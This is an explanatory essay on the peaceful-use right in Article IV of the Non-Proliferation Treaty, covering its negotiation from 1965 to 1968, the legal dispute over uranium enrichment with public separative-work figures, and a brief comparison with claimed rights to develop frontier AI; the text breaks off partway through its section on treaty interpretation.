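# Claimed rights to peaceful technology development, from Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to AI

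## What Article IV promises, and the terms needed to follow the dispute

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is a 1968 agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. About 190 states belong to it. Most of them have promised never to acquire such weapons, but under Article IV they keep an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. Governments have argued for more than fifty years over what that right covers, who may limit it and whether a state can lose it.

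Their argument raises the general question of what right states keep to develop a dangerous technology after agreeing to limit it. Governments have claimed similar rights in chemistry and biology, and some now claim them in artificial intelligence. A peaceful-use right is a claimed right to develop a technology for non-military purposes.

### The exchange in the treaty

The United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) publishes the full text on its page *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. The treaty divides its parties into two classes. Nuclear-weapon states are those that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, namely the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state.

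Under Article I, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone and not to help non-nuclear-weapon states make them. Under Article II, the non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to receive, make or otherwise acquire them. Article III requires the non-nuclear-weapon states to accept international inspection of their nuclear material. Under Article IV, all parties keep the right to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and promise to cooperate in doing so. Under Article VI, all parties promise to negotiate in good faith towards ending the nuclear arms race and towards disarmament.

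Lawyers disagree about whether this was strictly a bargain. Joyner and Roscini (2015), in *Is There Any Room for the Doctrine of Fundamental Rights of States*, describe Article IV as an important part of a "Grand Bargain" between nuclear-weapon and non-nuclear-weapon states. Shaker (2016), the online edition of a 1980 history of the negotiations, treats the article as compensation to the non-nuclear-weapon states for renouncing the bomb, and adds that most of them had never wanted one, so the compensation looks like a free gain. In the Arms Control Association's *Misinterpreting the NPT*, a review of a book by Joyner, Norman Wulf, who was primarily responsible for US policy on the treaty from 1998 to 2002, rejects the idea of a quid pro quo. He argues that non-nuclear-weapon states wanted non-proliferation for their own security, because it assured them about their neighbours.

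If states promised not to build weapons in exchange for access to technology, then a state that cannot get the technology can complain that the other side has not kept its part of the bargain. In Wulf's view, the balance between the articles is a political necessity, and a state that thinks the balance has shifted has no legal grievance on that ground alone.

### Enrichment, reprocessing and inspection

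Most of the dispute over Article IV concerns two processes, enrichment and reprocessing. According to the US Department of Energy's *Uranium Enrichment, Explained* (2025), natural uranium is more than 99% uranium-238 and about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. CSSS JMCNS's *NPT Briefing Book* (2019), a handbook from two research centres, puts the share needed at about 3% for the common light-water reactor and about 90% for a fission weapon.

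Operators usually enrich uranium with gas centrifuges. They feed the uranium, as a gas, into a rapidly spinning cylinder. The heavier uranium-238 moves towards the wall, and operators draw off the slightly richer gas at the centre and pass it to the next centrifuge in a chain called a cascade. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Uranium Enrichment* (2021) notes that a country can rearrange the same centrifuges to make either reactor fuel or weapon-grade uranium, of which 25 kilograms is enough for a bomb.

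The percentages are a poor guide to how much work separates the two products. The CSSS JMCNS handbook notes that enriching uranium from 0.7% to 1% may take as much work as enriching it from 10% to 90%. A state with a working fuel plant has therefore already mastered the technique and done much of the work that a weapon requires.

In reprocessing, plant operators dissolve spent reactor fuel in acid and chemically separate out the uranium and plutonium. The plutonium can go back into reactors or, if its isotopic composition is suitable, into weapons.

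The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which began work in Vienna in 1957, was founded both to promote peaceful nuclear energy and to check that nobody diverts it to other uses. These checks are called safeguards. The state keeps accounts of its nuclear material, and inspectors compare the accounts with what they find. Safeguards are meant to detect diversion, but they do not physically prevent it.

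The IAEA's Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, oversees the inspectors. It can make a non-compliance finding, a formal decision that a state has broken its safeguards agreement. In *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy*, Goodman (2026) says that safeguards create a legal presumption that inspected activities are peaceful, which no longer holds if the state diverts material or works in secret.

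### Freedom to develop and entitlement to supply

Early in the twentieth century, the American legal philosopher Wesley Hohfeld distinguished two meanings of "a right". *The Dormancy, Rise and Decline of Fundamental Liberties of States* (Neff, 2015) applies his distinction to governments. A claim-right allows its holder to compel someone else to do something or refrain from it. For example, a creditor has a claim-right to repayment because the debtor has a duty to pay. A liberty is a weaker right that allows its holder to act without breaking an obligation. People with freedom of speech may speak, and nobody has a right to stop them, but nobody has to listen.

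Applied to technology, the distinction gives two versions of the peaceful-use right. The weaker is a freedom to develop, which other states may not forbid but need not help with. The stronger is an entitlement to supply, under which other states must share equipment, materials or knowledge. A state with only the freedom may build an enrichment plant on its own or with help from a willing seller, but it could demand centrifuges from other states only if it also had the entitlement.

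Active hindrance falls between forbidding and declining to help. On Neff's account of a liberty, the rest of the world has no duty in the strict sense; it only lacks a right to stop the holder. The jurist Hans Kelsen argued, in a passage that Joyner and Roscini reproduce, that a right to one's own conduct also gives everyone else a duty not to prevent that conduct. Refusing to sell a centrifuge is consistent with either view. Sabotaging one would breach the duty Kelsen describes, whereas on Hohfeld's scheme the victim would have to point to a separate rule, such as the ban on armed force. So two governments that agree on a mere freedom to develop may still disagree about what others can do to obstruct it.

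### Paragraph 1: what the parties keep

The first paragraph of Article IV is a single sentence. It rules out any reading of the treaty that would limit an "inalienable right", held by every party, to pursue "research, production and use of nuclear energy" for "peaceful purposes". It also sets two conditions, that the right is "without discrimination" and that its exercise must be "in conformity with Articles I and II".

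Wulf, in his Arms Control Association review, calls the opening a savings clause. Drafters of multilateral treaties often include one to make clear that the new obligations leave some other right unchanged. Such a clause is a rule for interpreting the rest of the treaty and obliges no one to supply anything, so paragraph 1 reads like a freedom to develop.

The words "in this Treaty" also confine the clause to the NPT, leaving open whether a limit may come from elsewhere, such as a supplier's own export law or the United Nations Security Council. Goodman observes that the UN and the IAEA are both older than the NPT, and in his view the treaty left their powers to impose penalties intact.

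"Inalienable right" is unusual language for a treaty. Joyner and Roscini compare it with Article 51 of the UN Charter, which opens similarly and protects an "inherent right" of self-defence. Goodman, who spent thirty years at the US State Department, concludes that the treaty recognises a right states already had as part of their sovereign right to use natural resources for their own ends.

MP-IDSA's *Will the 2026 NPT Rev Con Resolve the 'Inalienable Right to Nuclear Energy' Dilemma?*, a brief from an Indian defence institute, takes "inalienable" to mean "something that cannot be taken away or given away". That definition is hard to accept in full, because non-nuclear-weapon states give up one peaceful use of nuclear technology under the treaty. In the 1960s some governments hoped to use nuclear explosions for civilian purposes. Article II nonetheless bars non-nuclear-weapon states from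 acquiring any nuclear explosive device, whatever its purpose. Article V offers them only the benefits of such explosions, at a low charge and under international observation.

A defender of the literal reading can reply that the right never included explosives, since it extends only as far as Articles I and II allow. The right can then still be called "inalienable", but the word means much less, because what the right covers depends on where those limits lie.

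The text does little to clarify the limits, since it neither defines "peaceful purposes" nor lists permitted technologies. In *The Priorities for 2026 NPT Review Conference (4)* (2026), Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna claims a right to a full national fuel cycle, which would include enrichment. Goodman finds that the treaty does not address enrichment or reprocessing, and interprets this as general permission so long as a state does not use them to make weapons.

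The treaty divides its members into nuclear-weapon and non-nuclear-weapon states, but Article IV applies to both "without discrimination". Shaker records that Canada's delegate took this to mean "on a basis of equality", and under the preamble the benefits of peaceful technology should be available to both classes. The equality therefore covers only peaceful use, not the possession of weapons or the inspections that Article III requires only of non-nuclear-weapon states. The phrase becomes contentious when suppliers propose rules that would let states that already enrich uranium continue but have newcomers forgo enrichment.

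Conformity with Articles I and II means at least that a state cannot use Article IV to protect a weapons programme by calling it civilian. Wulf regards this condition as perhaps the clearest sign that the treaty puts non-proliferation first. But paragraph 1 does not mention Article III, which covers safeguards. James Acton, in Arms Control Wonk's *What Does Article IV Mean?* (2008), says the debate is usually about two questions: whether the right extends to enrichment and reprocessing, and whether it depends on compliance with safeguards despite that omission. Goodman answers yes to the second, because he reads the right as subject to the monitoring that Article III requires.

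### Paragraph 2: what the parties owe each other

The second paragraph adds duties to cooperate. All parties "undertake to facilitate" the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful nuclear energy, and have a right to take part in that exchange. Parties "in a position to do so" must also help develop peaceful applications further, especially in non-nuclear-weapon states, taking into account the needs of poorer regions.

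Wulf considers this language weak beside the flat prohibitions in Articles I and II. He argues that "facilitate" is much softer than "shall" and that "possible" leaves open what is possible. He is right about the softness, but he slightly overstates the contrast. The nuclear-weapon states also "undertake" their promises in Article I, and the sentence on helping to develop applications does contain a "shall". Paragraph 2 does not commit any party to a definite act. For example, it does not tell a state that wants a centrifuge which supplier must provide one, by when, or on what terms.

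American officials read it this way from the start. According to Shaker, Glenn Seaborg, then chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told a Senate committee that parties would have to cooperate only so far as they were in a position to, and that reciprocity might also count. Goodman likewise finds no right of access to any specific technology and no obligation on its holders to provide it. Both men spoke from the side of the largest suppliers, whereas Joyner, by Wulf's account, considers the duty absolute. The treaty's wording supports the American reading. Paragraph 2 is a weak entitlement to supply, because it imposes a real duty to cooperate but lets the states with something to give decide what that duty involves.

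Suppliers have given a fair amount of assistance. The IAEA's yearly spending on technical assistance rose from $2.5 million in 1968 to $156 million in 2024, and Goodman calculates that this is about 50% more than growth in prices, population and membership would explain. He credits the treaty with part of the increase, because donors put in extra money for NPT parties. This is evidence that suppliers take the promise seriously, but it hardly shows that a recipient could have insisted on the assistance.

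The vagueness has persisted because, in Goodman's experience, the parties can agree only to quote the treaty without elaboration. Some states will always object to text that asserts a right of access to particular technologies, and others will object to text that restricts it. The parties meet every five years to review how the treaty is working. The United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026) reports that the 2026 conference closed without agreement on its substantive work.

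### Frontier AI and the nuclear comparison

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. To train a model, computers repeatedly adjust its internal numbers until it performs well on large amounts of data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as additions or multiplications). The largest training runs exceed 10^25 FLOP and need many thousands of AI chips, which are processors built to do many of these operations at once. A compute threshold is a level of training compute above which a rule requires approval or forbids training. A capability limit applies to what a model can do, regardless of how much compute was used to train it.

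People compare AI with nuclear energy partly because both are dual-use technologies, meaning that their civilian and dangerous uses draw on the same equipment and skills. Centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material, and an AI model that finds software flaws for engineers to repair can also find them for attackers. In both fields, a few states lead and the others depend on scarce equipment, such as centrifuges or advanced chips, that few suppliers can make. A government that accepted a compute threshold could ask whether it may build freely below that threshold and whether anyone has to sell it the chips. NPT parties have been asking similar questions about nuclear technology since 1968.

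## How the clause was negotiated, 1965 to 1968

The first American and Soviet drafts of the treaty, both from 1965, had no article on peaceful uses. The two governments were arguing about whether the United States could share nuclear weapons with West Germany and other allies through a proposed NATO force. On civilian energy, the American draft only encouraged parties to accept IAEA or equivalent safeguards, and the Soviet draft did not mention safeguards.

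Much of what we know about the next three years comes from American files. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (2025), which led the American side of the talks, wrote a confidential history of them for the White House. The history is candid about motives, including unflattering ones, but gives only the American view of what other governments wanted.

### The demand for a peaceful-use clause

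The negotiations took place mainly in Geneva, in the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee. Its members were five NATO states, five Warsaw Pact states and eight nonaligned states, including Brazil, India, Mexico and Nigeria. France, one of the NATO members, refused to attend. The United States and the Soviet Union co-chaired the committee and drafted the treaty between themselves.

In August 1966 the United States raised the subject of peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers hoped to use for large excavations. The United States and the Soviet Union intended to reserve such explosions for the nuclear-weapon states. According to Shaker, other governments then began to fear that the treaty would bar them from other fields of nuclear technology too.

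Some of the strongest pressure came from rich countries. Willy Brandt, West Germany's foreign minister, told parliament in April 1967 that Germany would accept nothing that hindered peaceful nuclear energy, because its future as a modern industrial state depended on it. German officials also worried about losing the "spin-off", the civilian by-products of weapons research. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* (Burr, 2018), a collection of declassified American documents, includes a similar request from Japan's foreign minister, Takeo Miki, who asked in May 1967 that the treaty not hinder nuclear research and development. A month earlier, a State Department planner had warned that non-nuclear states feared "being frozen indefinitely into second class status".

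A critical account on the teaching site Nuclear Policy 101 (2021) says that negotiators recognised the "inalienable" right because their purpose changed midway through the talks, when they began to use the threat of proliferation by smaller states as leverage against the superpowers' growing arsenals. The timing fits, since the right was absent in 1965 and present in 1967. But leverage over disarmament cannot be the whole explanation, because West Germany, Italy and Japan were also asking about their own civilian industries.

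### The identical drafts of 24 August 1967

Mexico suggested ideas for a peaceful-use article in March 1967. An American delegate later traced the idea to the Treaty of Tlatelolco, the Latin American agreement of that year to keep nuclear weapons out of the region. The United States preferred to wait for nonaligned states to propose wording, which it could then accept as a concession. Soviet negotiators persuaded the Americans not to wait, and in May they agreed to a short Soviet draft. In a longer volume of its history, the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (2018) adds that the Soviet Union accepted American language on peaceful applications in August, so both governments probably contributed to the text.

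On 24 August 1967 the two governments presented separate but identical drafts. Article IV was then a single sentence. Its first half is now paragraph 1, and its second half preserved the parties' right to take part in exchanges of information and to contribute to the further development of peaceful applications. States were therefore free to help other countries, which may have reassured exporters that the treaty would not stop them, but importing states gained no right to that help.

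Shaker finds that the wording of the first half never changed after that day. In January 1968 the drafters made it a separate paragraph, at Mexico's suggestion, to distinguish the right to develop nuclear energy from the right to exchange information.

This chronology helps explain why paragraph 1 mentions Articles I and II but not Article III, on safeguards. Article III was blank in August 1967, so it would have made little sense to require conformity with it. It was blank because the superpowers could not agree on how IAEA inspection would apply to the members of Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, which had its own inspectors.

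It is harder to explain why nobody added the reference once Article III was in place the following January. The drafters did connect the two articles, but by having Article III refer to Article IV. A Soviet compromise of September 1967 (U.S. Department of State, 2018) required inspectors to apply safeguards in a way "designed to comply with Article IV", a phrase that is still in the treaty.

### Mexico's "duty to contribute"

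Jorge Castañeda, the Mexican ambassador, presented amendments on 19 September 1967. He called the draft "on the whole clearly satisfactory", but said it did not properly balance the obligations of nuclear and non-nuclear powers. Under his version of Article IV, reported in a telegram from Geneva to the U.S. Department of State, parties able to help would "have the duty to contribute, according to their ability" to nuclear industry and other peaceful applications, especially in non-nuclear-weapon states.

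The American delegation objected to what it called an "open-ended obligation". On 28 September it recommended replacing "duty to contribute" with "cooperate in contributing", the phrase the treaty now uses. If the Soviets refused, the delegation would fall back on only a right to contribute. Adrian Fisher, the agency's deputy director, found on 2 October that his Soviet counterpart, Alexei Roshchin, disliked the word "duty" as much as he did. Three days later Washington approved the new phrase and suggested, as an alternative, that parties be "encouraged" to contribute.

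Fisher showed Castañeda the revised text over lunch on 24 October. According to Burr, Castañeda tried to restore some of its earlier strength by proposing that parties in a position to do so "shall contribute alone or together". Fisher insisted on keeping "cooperate", and Castañeda did not dissent. The United States and the Soviet Union settled the wording between themselves in November, but the Soviet Union would not publish it until they had agreed on safeguards. It appeared on 18 January 1968 in the second pair of identical drafts, under which parties able to help "shall also co-operate in contributing".

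Mexico therefore obtained the strongest of the three formulas the Americans had considered. A state that must contribute has to give something, but one that must cooperate in contributing only has to take part in a common effort.

The co-chairmen had little enthusiasm for the amendment, but they wanted votes. The American delegation reported that many nonaligned governments would treat the response to Mexico as a test of whether the superpowers meant to force an unalterable treaty on them.

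### Proposals from Romania, Brazil and Nigeria

In October 1967, Romania, the only Warsaw Pact member of the committee to object seriously to the draft, proposed adding "on a basis of equality" before "without discrimination". Canada replied that the two phrases meant the same thing, and Romania did not pursue the point.

Brazil wanted far more, and on 31 October it proposed changes to Articles I, II and IV that would have allowed every party to develop nuclear explosives for peaceful purposes. It tried again in February 1968. Its foreign minister, José de Magalhães Pinto, accused the superpowers of denying developing countries the right to an autonomous technology. Washington had already explained to its allies that a device built for peaceful purposes can serve as a weapon or easily be adapted into one. Both co-chairmen refused to reopen the first two articles, which had taken them months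 to negotiate.

Nigeria was at first mainly concerned with the by-products of weapons research, which the preamble of the August draft said should be available to all parties for peaceful purposes. In November 1967 it proposed making this binding. The nuclear powers would have had to hand over "full scientific and technological information" through the IAEA and provide facilities for scientists from other countries to work with their experts on nuclear explosive devices. The second requirement seems hard to reconcile with their promise in Article I not to help anyone make such devices.

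Other delegations doubted that there was much to share. Sweden said that its reactor programme had not suffered from the lack of a weapons programme, and Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state, had called the industrial spin-off "infinitesimal". The delegate of the United Arab Republic (Egypt) feared that any mention of such benefits would implicitly endorse the military programmes that produced them. The reference to by-products stayed in the preamble. Shaker considers that it creates no binding commitment there, but he thinks the general exchange in paragraph 2 is broad enough to include by-products.

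### Article V and the promise of peaceful explosions

The superpowers were denying nuclear explosives to most of the world, so they had to offer a substitute. In August 1967 they offered a paragraph in the preamble, under which nuclear-weapon states would carry out peaceful explosions for other countries. Mexico asked for a full article that would require the nuclear-weapon states to "provide adequate means and facilities" and have countries make their requests through international bodies on which non-nuclear states had adequate representation.

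American officials were concerned that the Mexican text might rule out direct arrangements between two countries and might oblige the nuclear powers to supply excavation and engineering work as well as the explosive. They offered instead to make the benefits available through "appropriate international procedures", at a charge that excluded research and development costs. The Soviet delegation thought that nonaligned governments would insist on an international body, so the next American draft included one but still allowed bilateral services. When Ethiopia raised concerns about monopoly prices, an American delegate promised that foreign and domestic customers would pay the same.

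Article V became, in Burr's words, "virtually a dead letter." He attributes this to the American policy that peaceful nuclear explosives were the same as weapons and carried the same risks to public health and safety. That can be only part of the reason, because Rusk was already telling Japan in September 1967 that the devices were no different from weapons, shortly before his negotiators worked on the article.

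The promise itself also played a part, because the two superpowers had agreed to offer the service only if and when it became technically and economically feasible. Sweden and Canada also wanted international supervision of every explosion, partly to keep the treaty compatible with a future ban on all nuclear tests. Since the service depended on feasibility and a later test ban might restrict it, it could lapse without any government openly breaking its word.

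### The last changes, at the General Assembly

The co-chairmen issued a joint draft on 11 March 1968. It adopted Swedish and British amendments on disarmament and review conferences but left Article IV unchanged from January. By then the co-chairmen had rejected two further proposals on peaceful uses. Nigeria wanted parties to "undertake to facilitate" the exchange of information. Its delegate argued that participation requires a dialogue, and that a right to take part means little if those with something to share are not obliged to share it. Italy wanted a guaranteed supply of nuclear material and equipment.

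Italy had few energy resources of its own and, as Shaker notes, remembered its difficulties in obtaining German coal during the Second World War. In August 1967 its foreign minister, Amintore Fanfani, proposed that the nuclear powers sell fissionable material to other countries below the market price, with part of the payments going to a United Nations fund for development. The American delegation privately called this an expensive "bribe" for joining the treaty. The Americans replied to the more modest request of February 1968 by saying that the existing text already covered the supply of materials.

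The treaty then went to the General Assembly in New York, where the superpowers needed a large majority. Brazil had circulated a paper calling for wide negotiations on the draft, and American officials feared that the Assembly might rewrite or postpone it. Mexico helped prevent that. *Report of the Representative of Mexico, Ambassador Alfonso García Robles* (1968) describes his delegation's efforts to win over Latin American governments, and the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency credits the Mexicans with gathering support for more acceptable proposals.

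At the end of May the co-chairmen made three changes to paragraph 2. They took "undertake to facilitate" from Nigeria, added "equipment" and "materials" to meet Italy's wishes, and inserted a reference to developing areas in response to Chile.

| Text | Exchange between parties | Help with peaceful applications |
|---|---|---|
| American and Soviet drafts, 1965 | No article | No article |
| Identical drafts, 24 August 1967 | A right "to participate in the fullest possible exchange of information" | A right "to contribute" |
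| Mexican proposal, 19 September 1967 | A right to take part in exchanging scientific and technological information | Parties able to help "have the duty to contribute, according to their ability" |
| Identical drafts, 18 January 1968 | A right to take part in exchanging "scientific and technological information" | Parties able to help "shall also co-operate in contributing" |
| Joint draft, 11 March 1968 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
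| Final text, May 1968 | Parties "undertake to facilitate, and have the right to participate in" the exchange, now including "equipment, materials" | As in January, "with due consideration for the needs of the developing areas of the world" |

The American representative told the Assembly's First Committee that the new text recognised sharing as "a commitment to action" by nuclear powers and others able to contribute. Canada was more cautious and said that nobody intended unlimited gifts and grants.

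The Assembly also voted on a resolution commending the treaty. According to United Nations records, its sponsors revised it on 28 May because of widespread concern about peaceful uses. They added a paragraph stating that all signatories have the right to research, production and use, and "will be able to acquire" nuclear material, as well as equipment for processing, using and producing it. This is a firmer assurance about supply than anything in Article IV, but it appears only in the resolution's preamble.

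### What the negotiators settled and what they left open

Lawyers often consult a treaty's drafting history when its text is ambiguous, and on supply this history partly supports both sides. Exporters can point out that Mexico asked for a duty to contribute and did not get one. Importers can reply that the final changes all strengthened the paragraph and that the United States itself spoke of a commitment. On balance, the exporters have the stronger case because the vagueness about supply was deliberate.

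American officials removed the word "duty" because they considered it too open-ended. When Nigeria asked for a firmer undertaking, they told its delegate that the obligation had to be general. Governments that wanted a firmer commitment accepted this wording knowing that it fell short, although some hoped to improve on it later.

Enrichment is a less certain case. None of the peaceful-use amendments listed in the agency's history would have banned or even named it. Spain came closest to naming it, in a memorandum of 8 February 1968. According to the U.S. Department of State file, Spain wanted the clause on information to "refer specifically to the entire technology of reactors and fuels", which would naturally include enrichment. The co-chairmen kept their general wording. In 1967 and 1968, American officials privately assured several allies that the treaty would not forbid enrichment.

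Delegates discussed enrichment by name soon after the treaty opened for signature, at a conference of non-nuclear-weapon states in Geneva in September 1968. By then the question was access to the technology. Switzerland asked for knowledge "hitherto kept secret", particularly about enrichment, and Spain complained that withholding it was contrary to the spirit of Article IV. The conference preferred a milder text that invited the nuclear powers to keep the IAEA informed about what they might declassify. West Germany's delegate also said the treaty was not explicit enough to allow a clear definition of peaceful uses.

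In November 1967, Switzerland asked the co-chairmen for more precise definitions of terms in Articles I and II, and for compulsory arbitration of disputes about the treaty's meaning, but they gave no formal reply. When Australia pressed for a definition of "manufacture" at the General Assembly, the Americans made only general comments.

The negotiators were reticent partly because, in 1966, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, had proposed that the treaty state what it prohibited rather than what it allowed. They kept to that approach afterwards, and a list of permitted technologies would have gone against it. This suggests that the Americans thought the treaty's silence on enrichment made it clear enough that enrichment was allowed.

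According to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), American officials warned near the end of the talks that a country could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy" under the treaty, then withdraw and quickly acquire weapons. Preventing this would have meant restricting the civilian industries of West Germany, Italy and Japan, whose support the United States considered highly desirable, if not essential.

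## Whether the right covers uranium enrichment

The treaty never mentions enrichment, and governments and lawyers have interpreted this omission in three ways. On the broad reading, enrichment is part of the "inalienable right" because nothing in the treaty forbids it. On the conditional reading, the treaty permits enrichment under safeguards but does not guarantee anyone a particular technology. On the narrow reading, the right covers nuclear energy but not fuel production that inspectors cannot check in time to stop a bomb from being made.

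Iran and much of the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of about 120 mostly developing states, read the right broadly, as covering enrichment. Iran claims a right to a full national fuel cycle. The disagreement matters more because a plant that makes reactor fuel needs little change to make bomb material.

### How much of the work a fuel plant does

Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units (SWU). Suppose an operator feeds F kilograms of uranium into a plant and gets P kilograms of product and W kilograms of waste, with uranium-235 shares of f, p and w. The work is:

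SWU = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

V is zero for a half-and-half mixture and grows as the mixture becomes purer in either isotope, so the formula measures how far the plant has separated the isotopes. Because no uranium-235 is lost during enrichment, F/P equals (p − w)/(f − w).

If natural uranium is 0.711% uranium-235 and the waste is 0.3%, making one kilogram of 90% enriched uranium takes 0.897/0.00411, or about 218 kilograms of natural uranium, and leaves 217 kilograms of waste. This requires 1.758 + (217.2 × 5.771) − (218.2 × 4.869), or about 193 separative work units (SWU). The 25 kilograms needed for a bomb take about 4,800 SWU.

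An operator who pauses at a lower enrichment level has already done most of that work. The exact share depends on whether the operator leaves the waste from the later steps at the natural level and feeds it back in at the start, or strips it down to 0.3% uranium-235 like the rest. The total is 193 SWU either way, but feeding the waste back in uses more low-enriched uranium, so more of the work comes early.

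| Uranium enriched to | Share of the work done, if later waste stays at 0.711% | Share of the work done, if later waste falls to 0.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 3.67% | 73% | 64% |
| 20% | 92% | 90% |
| 60% | 98% | 98% |

A plant that needs a year to turn natural uranium into one bomb's worth of 90% material would need three to four months if it started from 3.67% uranium, four to five weeks from 20%, and little more than a week from 60%, not counting the time to rearrange the cascades. Commercial plants are much bigger. One that can fuel a single large power reactor does roughly 100,000 separative work units a year, so it could get from 3.67% to a bomb's worth in under a week.

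Iran accepted the 3.67% cap on uranium enrichment in a 2015 agreement with world powers. The Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no percentage, as the Grenada Chronicle's *Iran refutes UN chief’s claim that NPT caps enrichment* (2026) explained after the UN secretary-general suggested that it did.

Christopher Ford, who dealt with treaty compliance at the US State Department under George W. Bush, rejects a general right to enrich uranium mainly because it would allow every country to wait just short of a bomb. In *Obama's chance to set things straight on Nuclear Technology Rights* (2009), he argues that obtaining fissile material is the main obstacle to building a weapon, and that a state can expel inspectors with few consequences. This is a good argument for a treaty that excludes such a right, but whether the Non-Proliferation Treaty does so is a matter of interpretation.

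### The broad reading

Lawyers who defend the broad reading rely on the 1927 judgment in the *Lotus* case, a dispute between France and Turkey over a collision at sea. The Permanent Court of International Justice held that restrictions on a state's independence cannot be presumed. Lawyers have since taken this to mean that a state may do whatever international law does not prohibit. Daniel Joyner, an American law professor, uses this principle to argue that every party to the NPT may enrich uranium, because no article of the treaty prohibits it.

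In a 2011 debate with Ford, hosted by the think tank Carnegie in Washington, Joyner argued that the treaty's three purposes (non-proliferation, disarmament and peaceful use) are linked and presumably equal, according to Carnegie's summary (2011). If so, helping non-proliferation is not enough reason to narrow the right to peaceful use. In *Fundamental Rights of States in International Law*, Joyner (2016) argued that states have some fundamental rights as independent legal principles, and examined whether a right to peaceful nuclear energy is one of them.

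Article IV gives the broad reading some support, since it protects "production" as well as research and use. Article III gives it stronger support. It requires safeguards on "special fissionable material" (the IAEA's term for plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium), whether a state is producing, processing or using it. It also sets terms for exporting equipment for the "production of special fissionable material" to non-nuclear-weapon states for peaceful purposes. The drafters are unlikely to have regulated exports of enrichment equipment to states that were not allowed to enrich.

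Many governments agree, including some with no sympathy for Iran. Henry Sokolski, a former Pentagon official who directs the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center (NPEC) in Washington, opposes the broad reading, but in his introduction to *Reviewing the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* (2010) he attributes it to Japan, Germany, the Netherlands, Brazil, South Africa and the United States as well as to Iran. In the *Statement by Mr. Mikhail Kondratenkov* at the 2026 Review Conference, Russia maintained that the treaty does not restrict the fuel cycle, or the quantity or enrichment level of the material a party may hold, but that the party must accept safeguards and must not divert the material to weapons.

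In his reply to Joyner, Ford called the *Lotus* argument the strongest part of Joyner's case, but said that Joyner had treated the last words of paragraph 1 as if they had no effect. The *Lotus* principle applies only where states have accepted no restriction. Ford argued that the parties accepted one when they agreed that their nuclear activities must conform with Articles I and II.

This shows that the right has limits, but it does not settle whether the right covers a declared, inspected enrichment plant. Anyone who argues that it doesn't still has to show that enriching uranium for a reactor breaches Article II's ban on making nuclear explosives.

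The *Lotus* principle, under which states may do whatever international law does not prohibit, also gives Iran less than it wants. It leaves Iran free to develop enrichment but does not entitle it to supplies from other states, and that freedom would end if a new rule prohibited enrichment.

### The narrow reading

Ford's textual argument depends on the word "energy". Paragraph 1 protects research, production and use of nuclear energy. He thinks this could reasonably mean studying, generating and consuming that energy. A state can generate nuclear power with fuel it has bought, so on this view it can exercise the whole right without enriching uranium.

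But few people use the phrase so literally. Goodman notes that in non-proliferation policy the "peaceful use of nuclear energy" includes radiation therapy for cancer and food preservation, neither of which generates power. If "nuclear energy" means a whole field of technology, enrichment is part of it.

Under Article III, safeguards are meant to verify that states keep their obligations, "with a view to preventing diversion". Detection can prevent diversion only if it comes early enough for other governments to act. Robert Zarate argues in a chapter of Sokolski's *Falling Behind* (2008) that with the most dangerous materials, detection cannot come that early. A state could seize its stock of highly enriched uranium or plutonium all at once and have a weapon before anyone responded.

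A slow theft could also go unnoticed. Plants that handle uranium in bulk never measure it perfectly, and inspectors who keep their false-alarm rate to 5% or less must tolerate discrepancies equal to many bombs' worth of uranium. Zarate concludes that the right does not cover material and activities that the IAEA cannot effectively safeguard.

The separative-work figures support the technical part of this argument, especially for a large plant or for a state that holds 60% uranium. The legal part is weaker. Article III sets no deadline for detection and does not explicitly require a state to close a plant where inspectors would be too slow. Zarate acknowledges that the article seems to anticipate civilian production of even the most weapons-ready materials, but argues that it specifies what inspectors must cover, not what states may do.

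To fill this gap, Zarate turns to Article V, which offers parties the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosives instead of the devices. He finds the same idea in the preamble, which promises all parties the "benefits" of peaceful technology but not the technology itself. Suppliers could therefore sell the fuel and withhold the enrichment plant.

The comparison is a stronger argument against his position than for it. When the drafters wanted to forbid a civilian technology, they banned it expressly in Article II and wrote another article to compensate for the ban. They did neither for enrichment, although they knew that enriched uranium could be used in bombs.

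Zarate would also protect fuel-making only where it is economically beneficial. Sokolski, in the same volume, proposes that the treaty protect future civilian projects only if they can be financed without subsidies specific to nuclear power. The treaty contains no economic test and appoints nobody to apply one. A government that applied such a test would have to examine reactors as well as enrichment plants.

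Existing plants raise a further difficulty. In the June 2026 commentary *Getting Iran's right to enrich wrong*, Sokolski writes that the United States and others have let Japan, Brazil, Argentina, South Africa, the Netherlands and Germany make nuclear fuel. If inspectors cannot safeguard enrichment, that is true in those countries too. Sokolski proposes only that treaty members should not help any more non-weapon states to enrich or reprocess. Suppliers can adopt that policy without accepting the narrow reading, because Article IV lets them decide which technology to share.

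Ford makes a weaker claim for the narrow reading than its other supporters do. In a chapter of Sokolski's 2010 volume, he calls it the better interpretation but accepts that the broad one may be "legally available". In the debate with Joyner, he said only that the treaty does not rule out the narrow reading.

### The conditional reading and the drafting history

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out the rules that governments generally follow when they disagree about a treaty's meaning. Under Article 31, they start from the ordinary meaning of the words, read in context and in light of the treaty's "object and purpose". They also consider later agreements between the parties and how the parties have behaved. Under Article 32, they may consult the drafting history to confirm the result, or to settle the meaning if the text is ambiguous or leads to an absurd result.

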